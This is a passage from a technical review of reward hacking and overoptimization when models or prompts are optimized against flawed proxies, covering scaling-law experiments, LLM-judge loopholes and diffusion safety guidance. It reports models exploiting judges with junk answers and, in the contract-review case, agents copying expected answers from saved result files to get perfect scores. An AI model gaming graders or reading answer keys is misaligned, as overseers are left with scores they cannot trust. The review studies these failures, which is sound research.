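Systematic errors are more concerning because a moved embedding may not correspond to any prompt a person could write. The network has learned to generate from embeddings that its text encoder produces, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the moved embedding is one of them. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) studies the same problem in language models, where training can find vectors that work well as a prompt but whose nearest words look irrelevant to the task. It hypothesizes that for any text, some nearby vectors make the model do an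 unrelated task almost as well as the best prompt for that task would. If so, staying close to a harmless prompt doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour.

*MIRA* (2025) finds that reward hacking still occurs when a method leaves the network and the prompt unchanged and optimizes only the random noise from which an image generator starts. The paper traces the hacking to drift in the distribution of finished images and penalizes that drift directly.

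### A test small enough to solve

Na and colleagues compare their two methods in a test where each finished picture is a point in a plane. The base model draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 in each direction, and its mean $c = (1, 0)$ stands in for the prompt embedding. The safest point is $(1, 2)$. As in the earlier example, true safety is $\exp(-\tfrac12 d^2)$ and the wrong proxy is $\exp(-\tfrac12 d^4)$. The correct target is the base distribution reweighted by true safety, which is a normal distribution with mean $(1, 1)$ and variance $\tfrac12$ in each direction. The reweighting changes only the second coordinate of the mean, called the height below. The figures that follow are estimates calculated from the paper's definitions, and the paper does not report them.

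Consider first a single change of prompt for everyone, which can move the mean to a new height $h$ but leaves the spread alone. Its distance from the target is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{generated} \,\|\, \text{target}) = 1 - \ln 2 + (h - 1)^2.$$

The best shift stops at $h = 1$ and still leaves a KL of 0.31 nats, because the outputs remain too spread out. Both the correct signal and the wrong proxy have their maximum at height 2, so a developer who keeps raising the average score will end up there. The KL is then 1.31 nats, the same as with no intervention. The outputs at height 2 are the safest that any shift can produce, with an average safety of 0.50 against 0.18 for the base model. A developer who cared only about safety would be content with them, but they have lost their connection to the prompt, which the KL also measures.

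Exact reweighting makes no error at all with the correct signal. With the wrong proxy, its most likely output is at the height that solves $h = 2(2-h)^3$, which is 1.16. The proxy is nearly flat around the safest point, however, so many outputs lie further up and the mean is 1.42. The KL from the target is 0.39 nats. In the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{generated})$, it is 1.98, because the fourth power almost eliminates outlying pictures that the target would still include. (A normal distribution fitted at the peak gives only 0.20 and 0.40, which is too optimistic because it ignores the skew.)

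With this proxy, a shared shift can do better than exact reweighting, even though it is cruder. Its KL from the target is lower if it stops within 0.28 of the right height. For KL in the opposite direction, any height from 0 to 2 does better than reweighting, including no shift at all. But the proxy can't be used to determine where to stop.

The 0.31 floor doesn't apply to safe text embedding guidance, which moves the embedding separately for each image and at each step. In this test the predicted picture is $\hat{x}_0 = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,c$. Working through the chain rule for one update gives

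$$\text{push from embedding guidance} = \rho\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,g(\hat{x}_0) \times \text{push from data guidance}.$$

The two pushes have the same direction and differ only in size. Na and colleagues found embedding guidance more robust to the wrong proxy in this test, which they attribute to the method's use of the base model's likelihood. At least part of the result seems to have a simpler explanation in the formula, where embedding guidance follows the gradient of $g$ and data guidance follows the gradient of $\log g$.

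The difference is large where generation starts, at distance 2 from the safest point. With the wrong proxy, data guidance pushes eight times too hard there. Embedding guidance pushes about 50 times more weakly than it would with the correct signal, because the factor $g$ is only $e^{-8}$. This factor keeps the push bounded at every distance, which limits the damage, but the outputs that most need correction get hardly any. Data guidance would behave the same way, without changing the embedding, if it followed the gradient of $g$.

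The paper is ambiguous about the step size. Its algorithm uses the plain gradient, but a diagram of the method describes a normalized one, as in the parent method. If the steps are normalized, any two proxies that rank outputs identically produce identical pushes, because their gradients point the same way everywhere. Errors in the proxy's shape that leave the ranking unchanged then do no harm, as in best-of-n. Normalizing doesn't fix ranking errors, and it makes the step length independent of how far the picture still has to go.

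### How much of the error is the proxy's fault

Data guidance has a second source of error in this test because it uses the score of the average picture in place of the average score. With the correct signal, this makes the push $2 - \bar\alpha_t$ times the right size, so it is twice as strong as it should be at the start and correct at the end.

The total effect has a neat form if the sampler adds fresh noise at each of many small steps. Let $b$ stand for $\bar\alpha_t$ as it goes from 0 to 1. The predicted picture starts at the base mean and follows

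$$d\hat{x}_0 = \nabla \log g(\hat{x}_0)\, db + dW_b,$$

where $W_b$ is ordinary random motion. With the correct signal, the mean height ends at $2(1 - 1/e) = 1.26$ and the variance at 0.43, instead of 1 and 0.5. With the wrong proxy there is no simple formula, but a numerical estimate puts the mean at about 1.78.

| Method | Signal | Mean height | KL(generated‖target) | KL(target‖generated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
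| No intervention | None | 0 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| Shared shift, ideal stop | Not needed | 1 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Shared shift to the safest point | Either | 2 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| Exact reweighting | Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact reweighting | Wrong | 1.42 | 0.39 | 1.98 |
| Data guidance | Correct | 1.26 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Data guidance | Wrong | 1.78 | about 0.8 | about 5.5 |

The approximation alone causes a loss of 0.08 nats and the wrong proxy alone causes 0.39, but together they cause about 0.8. Computing the average score correctly would therefore remove roughly half of data guidance's loss in this test, even with the same bad detector. The two errors reinforce each other because the fourth-power proxy penalizes distant pictures so heavily. The correct average accounts for the chance that a picture now far from safety will finish closer, but the approximation uses a single prediction, which leaves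 that chance out.

*Steepest Guidance* (2026) covers the opposite extreme, where the base model is a normal distribution and the reward is linear. The paper shows that a plug-in estimate of the guidance is unbiased in this case, so the bias comes from curvature in the score or from a more complicated base model.

Real image generators have both. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) points out that early in generation the possible finished pictures often fall into separate groups, and their average may not resemble any of them. In its example with ring-shaped data, the average falls in the empty middle of the ring. Something similar probably happens when a noisy image could still become either a clothed or a nude figure, and NudeNet scores a blur of the two.

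Porteous and colleagues measured how much error this can cause even when the signal is perfect. Their base distribution had two clusters, and the reward favoured points near a line. Correct reweighting would have drawn about half of the samples from each cluster, but guidance based on the single prediction drew about 99% from the cluster nearer the line. They show that the method behaves roughly as if the reward had been multiplied by a number greater than 1, so it gives too much weight even to a correct signal.

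Na and colleagues bound the error in the score. If $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the average score and the score of the average differ by at most $L$ times the average distance of the possible finished pictures from their mean. The bound tightens as the picture takes shape. It also applies to embedding guidance, which uses the same approximation. However, both methods follow the gradient of the score, and the bound covers only the score's value.

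### An output that fools the scorer

The proxy in the Gaussian test has the wrong shape but ranks outputs correctly. The comparison changes when the ranking is wrong. Suppose that 1% of the base model's outputs are bad but score higher than everything else. Best-of-n returns one of these outputs whenever its $n$ samples include one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. That is 15% for $n = 16$, 47% for $n = 64$ and 92% for $n = 256$.

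Now suppose the developer uses the same scorer to choose among 64 wordings of a safety instruction, generating 100 outputs with each and keeping the wording with the highest average score. If the wording has little influence on how often the flaw appears, the flaw's rate stays near 1%. If ordinary outputs score 0.6 on average and flawed ones score 1, a wording that doubles the flaw's rate to 2% raises the average score by only 0.004, which ordinary differences between wordings would easily outweigh.

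The result is very different if one of the 64 wordings elicits the flaw 90% of the time. Its average score is 0.96, so the developer selects it, and nearly every user then gets flawed outputs. The chance of this depends on how many prompts the developer tries. If one possible prompt in 1,000 elicits the flaw this often, a person who writes ten prompts has a 1% chance of including one, and an automatic search over 5,000 has a 99% chance.

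Searching over prompts is thus a form of best-of-n in which the candidates are prompts instead of outputs. The scorer rates each prompt on many outputs, so random errors largely average out, but systematic errors remain. Prompt search also lacks best-of-n's guarantee that an output's probability is multiplied by at most $n$, because a single instruction can turn a one-in-a-million output into the usual one. For the same reason, a prompt can bring out good outputs that the base model almost never produces and that best-of-n would need an impractical number of samples to find.

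The effects of the two methods can also compound. If an optimized prompt raises the flaw's rate from 1% to 5%, best-of-16 then returns a flawed output 56% of the time instead of 15%.

### Reachable behaviour

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, puts training, selection and prompt optimization into one framework. With a given budget, each method can reach some set of output distributions. Wahi defines the gap for each distribution as the difference between its average proxy score and its average true reward. A method is exposed to a flaw in the proxy only if its set includes distributions that favour the flawed outputs. Even then, a search may not find those distributions, and a large set may be harder to search.

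Distance from the base model does place some limit on the gap. If the proxy's error always lies within an interval of width $M$, and the new distribution has KL divergence $D$ from the base, the gap can change by at most

$$M\sqrt{D/2}.$$

This holds for all three methods if the developer knows $D$. When the errors span one point, the limit is 0.22 for a small intervention of 0.1 nats. For the 1.84 nats that best-of-16 can reach, the limit is 0.96, which rules out very little.

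The limit grows with distance from the base, but it doesn't reliably rank methods by their largest gap. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs. All have a true reward of zero, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. Two methods can each stay at the base, where the gap is one third, or move to one other distribution. Method A can move to (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), which is 0.280 nats from the base, and method B to (0.333, 0.4, 0.267), which is only 0.013 nats away. Although A moves much further, its move makes the second output less likely, so its largest gap remains one third. B's move makes that output more likely and raises the gap to 0.4.

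If method B can reach everything that method A can, it is valid to rank them by their worst gaps, and B's is at least as large as A's. Wahi notes that, for training and prompting, it has to be shown for the particular model and budget that training can reach everything prompting can, and that the ranking would still describe only the worst case. People sometimes assume this is true of training because it can change so much more.

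Developers usually limit a prompt's text rather than the behaviour it produces. A cap on the number of edits or added examples keeps a prompt easy to review, and reviewers can spot a copied answer or a suspicious instruction. But the cap doesn't give a value for $D$, because one added line can change the output distribution greatly while a long addition can leave it almost unchanged. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt scored much better mainly because it used words that the judge scored highly.

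Wahi also works through an example with five possible outputs and two flawed proxies. The first proxy overrates two poor outputs that the base model produces 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. The second gives its highest score to a worthless output that the base model produces half the time. The example models prompting with a simple family of distributions that has one parameter, $t$, ranging from $-2$ to $2$. The table gives the true reward.

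| Method | Rare outputs overrated | Commonest output overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-n at its best n | 0.68 (n = 8) | 0.31 (n = 1) |
| Best-of-n, very large n | 0.10 | 0 |
| Prompt stand-in, full budget | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The prompt stand-in does far better than unrestrained selection, and almost as well as selection with the ideal n, when the flaw is in rare outputs. If the flaw is in a common output, the stand-in does nearly as badly as the worst selection, because a modest shift is enough to make that output dominant.

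The good result in the first column also depends on the budget. Raising $t$ from 2 to 4 in the same formula lowers the true reward from 0.60 to 0.40, because the distribution then favours the two overrated outputs. The stand-in avoided this drop because its strength was capped, and a cap of n = 8 does the same for best-of-n.

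## Language-model experiments that keep a second, trusted score

Wahi's five-output example defines the true reward. With real language models, experimenters optimize outputs against the proxy and grade the same outputs with a trusted "gold" score that the optimizer does not use. They then plot both scores against the strength of optimization. The gold score can come from a larger reward model, a program that checks answers, or human raters.

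### The original curves

The design goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

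In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and gold scores measured from the base model's average, two formulas fit the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$, which controls the early gain, and $\beta$, which controls the decline. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the base model, where its slope would be infinite.

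The paper doesn't report how much of the gain is lost by optimizing too far, but the formulas can be used to estimate it. If best-of-n gains the most at n = 100, a developer who chooses n = 1,000 still keeps about 92% of that gain. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run twice as long as the ideal one would keep only 61% of the gain, and a run three times as long would score below the base model.

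Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score declined more slowly. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels improved the gold score substantially, while repeating the same labels four times in training made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

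As KL increases, reinforcement learning improves and then worsens the gold score more slowly than best-of-n does. This doesn't show that it copes better with a wrong proxy, because training can also increase KL through changes that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, but they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

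The gold score's decline also means that the proxy's errors can't be only independent, normally distributed noise, because the gold score would then have kept rising. Gao and colleagues suspect that optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better may also give high scores to answers that are far too long.

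*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fit these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. A correction for answer length changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline.

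*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and addresses how hard to push for a given amount of data. In its theoretical model, the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, pushing harder has little or no benefit. Since the KL of best-of-n is roughly $\log n - 1$, twice as many comparisons justify about twice as large an n. The benefit of more data is small, however. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The same pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels,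 but the paper doesn't test labels that are wrong in a consistent direction.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If proxies fail on unusual answers, a selection method could mark such answers down. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this for best-of-n with a technique it calls caution. The method has three steps:

1. Freeze the reward model and record its internal activations $T(x,y)$ at one layer, for answers that the base model wrote to ordinary training prompts.
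2. Train a small second network $P$ to predict these activations.
3. For each new candidate, subtract the prediction error from the reward: $r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$. Return the candidate with the highest result.

The second network predicts well on answers like those it was trained on and badly on others, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Caution adjusts each answer's score separately, whereas Huang and colleagues' pessimistic sampling limits how far the whole output distribution can move.

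The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST as the reward model, with correct answers as the gold standard. The predictor was trained only on prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard contains other kinds of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

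| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked better than combining the two scores. Using the reward model on those tasks made the results worse, and the penalty only partly offset this.

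Some of the benefit probably comes from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. A short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. The prediction target also mattered. When the second network predicted the activations of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

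Caution protects against flaws that are rare in the base model's own answers. If the base model often produces a certain harmful answer, that answer is familiar, so the penalty won't remove it.

Reward-model ensembles instead use disagreement as the warning sign. Several reward models score each answer, and the method lowers the score when they disagree. In an extension of Gao and colleagues' set-up, these conservative ensembles reduced overoptimization, both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels wrong. Their main weakness, according to Wahi, is that the models can share a bias, for instance toward long answers, and then agree on scores that are wrong.

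### Which flaw gets exploited

A judge can have many flaws that never matter in practice. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a model would exploit first. They trained a small language model on math problems, rewarded only by a language-model judge, while a hidden rule-based program checked the answers. Some judges accept absurd answers as correct, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

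Their prediction multiplies how often the model produces a given pattern by how often the judge accepts it, both of which a developer can measure before training. They call the product exposure. In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited the judge, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs.

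A judge's accuracy on a standard test is a poor guide to whether a model will learn to exploit that judge. In one comparison, a judge with 97.9% accuracy accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while a judge with 93.3% accuracy accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

The problem arises more easily in these runs than it otherwise would. The original model produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to produce them more often. Without that fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. It also never appeared on easy problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so a fake answer gains most when nearly all the honest attempts fail.

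Exposure should matter for input steering too, since a prompt that makes an exploitable pattern more common raises its exposure in proportion.

### Refining text and prompts against a judge

There is less evidence of this kind for steering a model through its inputs. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied a loop in which a language model rewrites an essay using a judge's comments and scores. Each draft and its feedback become part of the next input, and the model's weights stay fixed. They started with 23 college application essays and ran five rounds of revision, with the same model as both author and judge. Three people rated every draft using the judge's instructions.

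With GPT-3.5, the judge scored the revised essays much higher than the human raters did, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were improving in the later drafts.

The gap seems to come largely from the conversation history. A second copy of the GPT-3.5 judge that saw each essay on its own gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. The judge itself became less reliable as the loop went on, whereas the proxy in Gao and colleagues' experiments stays the same while the answers change. Giving each draft to a fresh judge may therefore prevent much of the damage. But Pan and colleagues tested only two models, both now old, and their loop improves a single essay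 rather than a prompt that a system reuses.

The best evidence on reusable prompts comes from a field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), which describes several months of automatic prompt optimization for contract review and similar work. In the case mentioned earlier, the revised prompt told the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary in each explanation. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the model's precision at finding defective clauses didn't change. This is reward hacking, but not overoptimization in the stricter sense, because precision, the independent measure, didn't fall.

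In another case, a software error did more damage. It reversed some of the reference labels, so the system counted correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In a best-of-n system, the same labels would have led to some bad choices among answers, but the model would still have had its instructions about tax. However, a reviewer who reads the prompt can see that the rules are gone and put them back.

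Wahi also tried to fix a judge of code quality by rewriting its instructions, but four rounds of rewriting did not improve its agreement with the reference scores. Having the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

These numbers are rough. The test suites contained between 9 and 100 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. No suite has a number of cases that could produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two rates probably come from different sets of cases. In the largest suite, an optimized prompt gained 11.1 points on the cases used for optimization and 10.5 on the 19 held back. The similar gains suggest that the prompt was not just fitted to the cases used for optimization. But the same judge scored both groups, so a prompt that exploited flaws in the judge's scoring could have produced the same result.

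The pressure a prompt search exerts depends on how much the score varies between prompts. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimized system prompts for true correctness, without a flawed proxy. The search worked on a test of following precise instructions but made no progress on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. On those problems, scores varied more by chance between answers to the same prompt than they did between prompts, and a prompt that helped with one problem often hurt on another.

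A biased judge could be especially dangerous for prompt search. If the search tests each prompt on 60 answers, a prompt's measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 6.5 percentage points, which can hide a real improvement of 2 or 3 points. A phrase that the judge is biased toward can raise the score on every problem by far more than that. The search would then mostly find such phrases, even if better prompts exist.

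### One proxy, three methods

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimization in reinforcement learning, direct preference training and selection. But no one seems to have run prompt optimization, best-of-n and fine-tuning against the same proxy and plotted a trusted score for all three.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, come closest. They gave a language model written regulations and rewarded it for plans that scored well in a simulation. In 32 of the environments, the regulations had real loopholes that the authorities later closed. Each method could generate the same number of plans, and a judge checked which of these loopholes the plans had rediscovered.

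| Method | Known loopholes found | Plans that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 79.3% |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 90.9% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes, but the prompt search that evolved a population of candidates found about as many as best-of-n. Methods that left the model's weights unchanged therefore still exploited loopholes. Liu and colleagues counted loopholes but didn't measure how plan quality changed as each method optimized harder, so the results don't show which method loses the least quality. The methods also had different information. Reinforcement learning and repeated prompting received a growing list of closed loopholes, while best-of-n drew all its plans in one pass without that feedback.

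### What a gold score can miss

When the gold score comes from another model, the experiment measures only the errors that the two models don't share. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxies learned from the gold model's labels and had the same GPT-3 architecture. If both models overrate confident-sounding answers, both scores rise and the experiment misses the harm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want.

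A stronger judge helps to some extent. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to fool a judge with 3 billion parameters by writing very long replies, repeating earlier turns or offering several replies at once. All these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't used in training, though the paper doesn't report that they stopped working.

The design also assumes that the optimized system can't access the grades. In early runs of Wahi's contract suite, agents copied the expected answers from saved result files and got a perfect score on 47 cases. Without access to the files, the score was 68.1%. One case was impossible to pass honestly because its answer key mistakenly listed an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, and this revealed the cheating.

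Most of these experiments measure helpfulness, correctness or writing quality, and it isn't clear how well the results apply to safety. Gold curves show average scores, which rare harms barely change. If one answer in 1,000 is ten standard deviations worse than normal, the average gold score falls by only 0.01 standard deviations. The test prompts are also mostly ordinary requests, whereas a safety classifier has to deal with people trying to get past it.

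## Image experiments that apply one classifier to the image or to the text embedding

The image experiments allow a closer comparison than the language-model experiments because Na and colleagues tested data guidance and embedding guidance with the same detectors and the same generator. These experiments come closest to testing whether embedding guidance's advantage in the Gaussian test carries over to a real generator.

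Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4. For nudity, the proxy was NudeNet's summed confidence. For violence, it was based on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The better a picture matched a few words about violence, the lower its safety score. To remove an artist's style, Na and colleagues used the picture's CLIP match with the word "art" minus its match with the artist's name.

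They tested the methods on three published sets of adversarial prompts, two for nudity (95 and 200 prompts) and one for violence (250 prompts). They measured what share of the pictures a grader judged safe, and how closely each picture resembled the one the unmodified model generated for the same prompt. Blocking more content usually changes the pictures more, so they ran each method at several strengths. Embedding guidance had the best trade-off on all three sets. Data guidance also did well on violence. DUO, a fine-tuning method, was the strongest of the earlier methods on nudity but was less effective on violence.

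In a separate comparison of running times, 8% of the base model's pictures passed as safe. With embedding guidance at one of its stronger settings, 92% passed, and their similarity to the originals was 0.84, where 1 means identical. That setting took about three times as long as ordinary generation and used more than five times the memory, though half-precision arithmetic reduced both.

### Ordinary captions

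Na and colleagues also generated pictures for 3,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. FID measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. A higher CLIP score means a closer match to the caption. The table includes three earlier methods for comparison.

| Method | What it changes | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
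| Base model | Nothing | 23.22 | 31.96 |
| Data guidance | Half-formed image | 26.90 | 29.97 |
| Embedding guidance | Prompt embedding | 22.00 | 31.14 |
| SLD | Half-formed image | 24.32 | 31.29 |
| SAFREE | Prompt embedding | 28.39 | 30.27 |
| DUO | Weights | 23.27 | 31.90 |

The COCO test is the paper's best evidence on how the two guidance methods behave when the safety signal is wrong. Everyday captions rarely call for nudity, so nearly every correction in this test is a response to a false alarm. Both methods acted whenever the unsafe score reached 0.01, so even a low score could trigger them. Data guidance lost 2.0 points of CLIP score and embedding guidance lost 0.8.

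Embedding guidance even had a lower FID than the base model. Na and colleagues attribute this to the part of its guidance that preserves the base model's likelihood, but the drop is small and the table has no error bars. ESD, a fine-tuning method, also had a lower FID than the base model, at 22.85, but it lost almost as much CLIP score as data guidance did.

SLD, an earlier method, pushes the half-formed image away from what the model would generate for a list of harmful keywords. SAFREE, another earlier method, removes the components of the prompt embedding that resemble such keywords, without using the image. SAFREE has the worst FID in the table, and SLD did better than data guidance on both measures, so changing the embedding doesn't protect image quality by itself. Embedding guidance may work well partly because it gets feedback from the image as it forms.

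### Differences in tuning

The two guidance methods used the same detector with different settings. Na and colleagues tuned the strength of each method separately and took the COCO figures from the middle of each method's range, without matching the methods on how much nudity they blocked. If data guidance blocked more at its middle setting, some of its extra damage to ordinary pictures would result from that stronger protection. In the violence tests, the trigger thresholds also differed, at 0.05 for embedding guidance and 0.1 for data guidance.

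The paper also gives no rescaled score for the nudity tests, though it gives one for artist styles. Data guidance needs a positive score because it follows the gradient of the score's logarithm, and NudeNet's safety score is never above zero. The missing detail could matter a lot on ordinary captions. Let $u$ be the detector's total confidence that it sees nudity. If the code used $-\log u$, the push at $u = 0.01$ would be 100 times the gradient of $u$, so the faintest false alarms would cause the largest corrections. With $\log(1-u)$, the push would be about the same size as that gradient.

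Na and colleagues did not vary the quality of the proxy in the image tests, so the tests don't show how either method's results change with proxy quality. A further test could weaken NudeNet in steps, for example by making it ignore some body parts, and grade the images with a detector that still covers all of them.

### Artist styles and newer models

The two methods were closer when the task was to remove an artist's style. GPT‑4o chose the most likely artist for each picture from five names. When either method was used to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT‑4o still recognized it in 30% of the pictures prompted for it, down from 100%. It recognized the four other artists 83% of the time with data guidance and 85% with embedding guidance, compared with 89% for the base model.

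For the living artist Kelly McKernan, embedding guidance reduced recognition from 90% to 10%, and data guidance reduced it to 30%. But the test had 20 prompts per artist, so these rates probably represent 2 and 6 pictures. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Embedding guidance was slightly worse at keeping the other four styles recognizable, at 65% against 68% for data guidance.

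These tests used different safety scores as well as different strengths. A difference of CLIP scores can be negative, so data guidance couldn't use it and instead used a ratio that stays between 0 and 1. Near typical CLIP values, the ratio changes by only about 0.02 when the difference changes by 0.1. That partly explains why the strength settings were 200 and 2,000 for data guidance and 5 and 15 for embedding guidance.

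Na and colleagues then applied embedding guidance to five newer or faster generators, using the 250 violence prompts. The table gives the strongest setting they report for each generator.

| Generator | Judged safe, before → after | Similarity to original | CLIP score on COCO, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 11% → 70% | 0.60 | 32.67 → 32.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 12% → 68% | 0.57 | 33.44 → 32.93 |
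| SDXL | 4% → 77% | 0.80 | 33.80 → 33.02 |
| LCM | 2% → 80% | 0.48 | 30.19 → 29.23 |
| PixArt-α | 8% → 76% | 0.56 | 32.06 → 30.85 |

The method works on generators with quite different designs, and FID on ordinary captions rose by less than 1.5 in every case. But Na and colleagues didn't run data guidance on any of these generators, so the evidence that data guidance does worse on COCO comes from one model from 2022.

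Embedding guidance also gives worse results once its strength is raised far enough. In a small side experiment, Na and colleagues used it to balance the apparent gender of people in pictures of nurses and farmers. The share of male-looking nurses rose from 0% to 47% at the highest strength, but image fidelity visibly worsened as the strength increased.

### Grading with the detector that guides

In the main nudity results, NudeNet both guided the generator and graded the pictures. A nude that NudeNet misses gets no correction and then counts as a success. Guidance could even make such nudes more common by steering pictures toward nudity that NudeNet doesn't detect, which would raise the measured success rate.

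Na and colleagues recognized this risk and regraded one set of nudity pictures with a separate classifier from the company Falconsai. Some results shifted, but embedding guidance still blocked more than the other methods at a similar level of preservation, so its lead probably doesn't come entirely from NudeNet's blind spots. However, the check covered only 95 prompts and used one other automatic classifier, which may miss some of the same pictures. No people graded the results.

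The violence tests are better protected because CLIP guided the generator and a different model, GPT‑4o, graded the images. Scores from a second grader, Q16, correlated closely with GPT‑4o's (0.943). But Q16 uses CLIP's image features, so it isn't fully independent of the guide. The correlation also compares average scores for whole methods and settings, so the two graders' scores could still differ on many individual images.

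*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a cleaner design in an experiment that generates DNA sequences meant to switch genes on strongly. Lee and colleagues split their laboratory data in two and trained one predictor on each part. The first supplied the reward, and the second only graded the sequences. Errors caused by quirks in one part of the data therefore can't inflate the grade, although two networks of the same design may still share other errors.

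### Image-side guidance with a higher threshold

Data guidance's poor result on ordinary captions doesn't seem to be typical of all methods that push the image. Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, describe a method that works on the image side and barely affects ordinary pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4. At each denoising step it does the following:

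1. Estimate the finished picture.
2. Compute the probability that the picture contains the forbidden content. One version compares its CLIP match with 17 words about nudity to its match with 100 everyday nouns. Another asks a vision-language model a yes-or-no question and compares the probabilities of the two answers.
3. If the probability is above 0.5, add some fresh noise and push the image down the gradient. Otherwise leave it alone.

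NudeNet graded the results, so guide and grader were different models.

| Measure (Stable Diffusion v1.4) | Base model | CLIP as guide | Vision-language model as guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity rate, Ring-A-Bell prompts | 74.7% | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| Nudity rate, MMA-Diffusion prompts | 95.2% | 15.5% | 11.5% |
| FID, 30,000 COCO captions | 20.50 | 20.73 | 21.11 |
| CLIP score, COCO | 31.48 | 31.48 | 31.18 |

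The threshold is probably a large part of the explanation. A method that acts only when the detector's probability of nudity is above 0.5 won't act on most false alarms, whereas Na and colleagues' data guidance acted on a score of 0.01. The damage they measured may therefore come more from the trigger and the shape of the score than from the decision to push the image. Tan and colleagues didn't compare their method with either of Na and colleagues' methods, so this is an inference across two papers with different detectors.

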